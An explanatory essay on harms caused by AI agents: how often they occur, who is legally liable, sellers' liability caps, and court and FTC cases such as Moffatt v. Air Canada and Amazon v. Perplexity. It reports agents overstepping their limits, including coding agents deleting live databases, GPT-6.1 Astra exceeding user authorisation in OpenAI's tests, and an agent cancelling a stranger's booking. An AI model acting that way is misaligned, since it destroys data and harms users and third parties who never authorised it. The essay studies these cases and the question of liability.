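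More capable models don't always behave worse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model it kept on sale, stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI ran this test itself, and half as many flags could still be a lot. But it also ran similar tests on GPT-6.1 Astra and didn't release that model because of the results, which makes the company's favourable results somewhat more believable.

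### How common is serious harm?

Four famous incidents in about 15 months are very weak evidence of how often agents do harm. Calculating a rate requires the number of harmful acts and the number of agents running, or ideally the number of actions they take, and none of these figures is public.

Codex alone had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026. If each gave it ten tasks a week, it would cause about 50 serious incidents a week, or about 2,600 a year, even if only one task in a million destroyed something valuable. The handful of cases in the news would fit that rate, a much lower one, or a much higher one in which most victims restored a backup and told nobody.

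Trends in the number of incidents are just as hard to interpret. Codex's user base grew sixfold between February and June. If incidents involving it had tripled over the same period, agents would have seemed more dangerous from the headlines, even though the risk per user had halved.

The counts also depend on what people choose to report. The public AI Incident Database builds its entries from published accounts. *Incident 1028*, a journalist's $31 grocery bill for eggs, is included because he wrote a column about it, and it counts for as much as Yue's inbox. A larger loss at a company that wanted to avoid embarrassment might never be published. Companies keep much longer lists of their own. A video that ran with CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported, citing Axios, that AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of AI security incidents.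 Without a definition of an incident or a count of the agents involved, that figure could reflect widespread harm or thorough record-keeping.

The most reassuring evidence is how few of the actions in Anthropic's data looked irreversible. Most of what agents do unattended is probably reading files, searching, and making edits that someone can undo. But some actions are much riskier than others. An agent with access to a company's live database can do more damage in one step than thousands of agents correcting spelling mistakes, so the owner of that database can learn very little from an average over all agents.

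Incidents are better evidence of how things fail than of how often. One deletion showed Railway that its direct connection needed an undo period, however rare such deletions were. Sellers could publish something closer to a rate, such as the number of unauthorised acts per million irreversible actions, because they can see far more of their agents' tool calls than any outsider can.

A company can estimate the risk from its own records, but, as with reliability tests, it needs many of them. A thousand tasks without a serious incident are still consistent with a true rate as high as about three in 1,000. This estimate also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, and Yue's real inbox didn't resemble the test inbox.

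## Responsibility: who answers for the agent's acts and the seller's claims

Who has to pay when an agent causes harm is a separate legal question from whether the seller broke the law in advertising the agent. An agent that books the wrong flight may cost its user $400 even though the seller promised nothing untrue, and a seller can face prosecution for a false claim about a product that never harmed a customer.

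An AI agent can't pay compensation because it isn't a legal person, so it can't own money, sign a contract or be a defendant. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the possibility of legal personality for some AI systems in a 2025 discussion paper, but for now courts can hold only people and companies liable, and often several are involved. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, PocketOS was the buyer, Cursor sold the agent, Anthropic had developed the model and Railway hosted the data. If none of them has to compensate the car rental businesses that couldn't find their bookings, those businesses bear the loss.

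### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot that could only answer questions. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people who travel because of a death. The chatbot replied that travellers could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out such late applications, as the law firm Lerners explains, but Moffatt didn't open the link. Airline employees later refused the discount, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference in price.

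Air Canada replied that Moffatt hadn't followed the proper procedure. It also denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer. According to Law360, the tribunal thought this denial amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both of the airline's arguments. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told people. Air Canada owed its users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which made the false answer a negligent misrepresentation. Having the correct policy on another page didn't help the airline, because customers can't be expected to check one part of a website against another, as Business Law Today notes. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate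 a B.C. man*), plus interest and fees.

The decision is a weak precedent because it comes from a small claims tribunal, not a court, and concerns a false statement rather than an action such as a payment. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract with Moffatt but never produced the relevant terms, as legal scholars discuss in an email thread (Daly, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). A company that produced its terms might have had more success with a disclaimer. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) sees the ruling as a small extension of older law, under which companies were already responsible for their pre-programmed tools.

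A California law has since ruled out a version of the airline's argument. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that somebody else was at fault.

### What the sellers' contracts cover

A company in Air Canada's position may try to recover its loss from the agent's seller, but the outcome depends mainly on their contract. Sellers write these contracts to leave most of the risk with the buyer. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. Anthropic's terms used the same formula but counted only six months of payments.

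| Highest possible compensation (2025 terms) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing subscriber at $20 a month | $240 | $120 |
| Long-standing subscriber at $200 a month | $2,400 | $1,200 |

To get even that much, users would first have to show that the company owed them something, which is hard when the service comes "as is". Consumer law overrides such terms in some places.

The marketing gives a different impression from the terms. OpenAI advertised in July 2025 that ChatGPT could handle complex tasks "from start to finish", but under its terms, users were not to treat the output as their only source of truth. Anthropic has published a customer's remark that he would trust Claude Fable 5 to run overnight, though a failure overnight could easily cost more than $1,200.

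Both companies promised to indemnify business customers, meaning they would pay a customer's legal costs and damages if somebody sued it, but the promise mainly covered claims about copyright and other intellectual property. It would help a firm whose agent produced a picture too similar to a photographer's work, but not one whose agent deleted a database. Payment by result doesn't cover such losses either. A seller that waives its $0.99 fee for a failed conversation still doesn't cover a $500 refund that the agent issued by mistake.

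These caps bind only the people who agreed to them. The gym customer whose place an OpenClaw agent cancelled had not agreed to any, so no cap would limit that customer's claim. But the customer would have to find out that an agent was responsible and then show that somebody had been careless.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A user's permission may not be enough to let an agent use another company's website. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tests this. The dispute concerns the Assistant, an agent in Perplexity's browser, Comet. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. It works inside the user's Amazon account and doesn't identify itself as an agent.

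Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out. According to PPC Land's summary of Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity did this knowingly. In November Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Amazon has to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year.

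On 9 March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to stop using its AI agent to access Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorised the access and that its customers' permission made no difference. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls calling the ruling "a shockingly poor effort". The appeals court paused the order, then threw it out on 4 August.

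In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026), writing for the three appeals judges, concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's Assistant as a tool. The law punishes "whoever" commits the offense, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither. Only the browser on the user's machine contacted Amazon's servers; Perplexity's servers never did. The court didn't decide whose permission an agent needs. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals for helping Perplexity get in.

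Each company described the agent's autonomy in the way that suited its case. Perplexity promotes its Teammates agents as able to "take ownership of ongoing work", but in court it argued that the Assistant is only software with no intent beyond what its user directs, like a browser that fills in a saved address. Amazon cited Perplexity's statement that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper" and argued that the company whose servers direct it should answer for it. Judge Eric Tung said at the June hearing that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to a report carried by Stockopedia. He offered one closer to Amazon's view, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity walks in.

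The ruling may not protect the newest agents. Comet runs on the user's computer, whereas each of OpenAI's dots has its own computer in the cloud. If a dot opened Amazon's website from there, OpenAI's machine would be contacting Amazon. Smith expressly left open what would happen on different facts. He also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. He noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service.

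Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents and should set the terms on which agents enter their sites, according to MLex's summary of the petition (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 21 September 2026). The company filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and began blocking Meta's Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site got a message that an unauthorised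 agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

So far, a user's permission seems to be enough to keep an agent like Comet's from violating the hacking law, but not enough to make Amazon serve it. The August ruling may also hurt users. If the shopper is the one who accesses the site, the shopper may also be the one who breaks its terms, and Amazon could close the shopper's account.

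### When a claim of autonomy is unlawful

An advertisement can be unlawful even if no agent has done harm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead customers about something important to their decision. It expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. Criminal fraud is harder to prove, because prosecutors must show that somebody deliberately deceived others to get money or property. Vague praise, such as "world-class", is usually lawful.

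DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and that it had no lawyers of its own. DoNotPay settled without admitting liability. The final order, issued in February 2025, required it to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a human professional unless it has evidence.

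The FTC only had to prove that DoNotPay lacked support for its claim, not that the chatbot was a bad lawyer. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises its "AI employee" as equal to a human worker could need results to back this up. By July 2026, even the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had matched the professionals on fewer than one project in six.

Air AI made a more direct claim about replacing staff. Much of its advertising promoted "Odin", a conversational AI that would save customers money by "replacing existing or future sales representatives with AI agents", according to the complaint quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In August the FTC (2025) asked a court to stop the company, alleging that it had promised buyers large earnings and full refunds but rarely honoured the refund guarantee, and that some buyers had lost as much as $250,000.

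Air AI settled in March 2026. The FTC announced an $18 million judgment, but the company and its operators couldn't pay it, so they owe only $50,000, a fifth of what a single customer may have lost. They also accepted a ban on selling business opportunities. The case gives little guidance on how well an agent must perform to replace a salesperson, because the FTC's allegations were mostly about earnings and refunds. A third company, Growth Cave, also made claims about AI software. Everything-PR puts the judgments in that case at $48.6 million, partly suspended because of inability to pay.

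The FTC has promised to pursue companies that deceive people about what their AI products can do. But DLA Piper (2026) counted only three deceptive AI marketing cases from April 2025 to February 2026. If agent washing is even roughly as common as Gartner estimated, most of it never leads to a case.

The criminal case against Albert Saniger concerns a claim of autonomy. In 2018 he founded Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any retail website after a single tap. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, April 2025) describes an indictment alleging that he told investors the app worked "without human intervention" except in rare cases, and that he raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors allege that the share of purchases completed automatically was "effectively zero percent", and that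 hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre typed in the orders. They also allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the true figure and told employees to keep it secret.

MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported in December that Saniger pleaded not guilty and that the court released him on a $250,000 bond. The alleged victims are Nate's investors. Customers who tapped "buy" may well have received what they ordered. If the allegations are true, the app could complete orders but not autonomously, and a test that looked only at completed orders would have missed the deception.

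British and European regulators can also act against misleading advertising under general consumer law. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. But these laws protect consumers, and many agents are sold to businesses.

### Where the loss should fall

The EU's new Product Liability Directive would shift more of the risk to the companies that make AI. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. An agent that wiped a family's photographs could therefore lead to a claim under it, but one that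 deleted a company's bookings or overpaid for groceries could not. The EU dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

In the US, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Depending on how Congress defined a third party, it might help the car rental businesses in the PocketOS case but not PocketOS, which had chosen to use the agent.

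The economic argument is that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should bear it. Suppose 100,000 companies let agents work near their live databases, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of losing $50,000 to a deletion. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, or $5 per company. If every company spent an hour worth $50 checking its access keys, that would cost $5 million, ten times the expected loss. If the hosting company could prevent nearly all the losses by adding an undo period for $100,000 a year, it should do so. If customers bore the losses, the host would have little financial reason to act, and each customer would sensibly skip the check.

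The same reasoning supports holding developers liable for faults in the model. Only the developer can retrain it, and one improvement reaches every product that uses it. OpenAI found in tests that GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond what users had authorised, which no buyer could have discovered as easily. But a developer can't see that a customer has left a powerful access key in an unrelated file. If it had to pay for customers' mistakes too, it would probably raise its prices or make the model refuse useful work.

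Sellers choose the scaffold, the default permissions and the advertising. Replit separated test databases from live ones after its agent deleted a customer's data. A seller that expects to pay for such a loss has more reason to do this beforehand. Liability would also make it expensive to advertise an agent as safe to leave unsupervised when it isn't. But many sellers are small. Air AI's operators could pay only $50,000, and a right to sue a company like that is worth little unless the law also requires it to carry insurance.

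Buyers know what the agent can reach and what a mistake would cost, and they profit from using it. These are good reasons to hold a company responsible to its own customers, as Air Canada was, just as employers generally answer for what their staff do at work. They are weaker grounds for leaving the whole loss with the buyer, particularly a consumer who can't inspect the model and who paid for an agent because the seller said it needed no watching. A company that compensates its customers could recover the money from the seller or developer whose mistake caused the harm, but under liability caps like those OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025, it would often recover only a small part.
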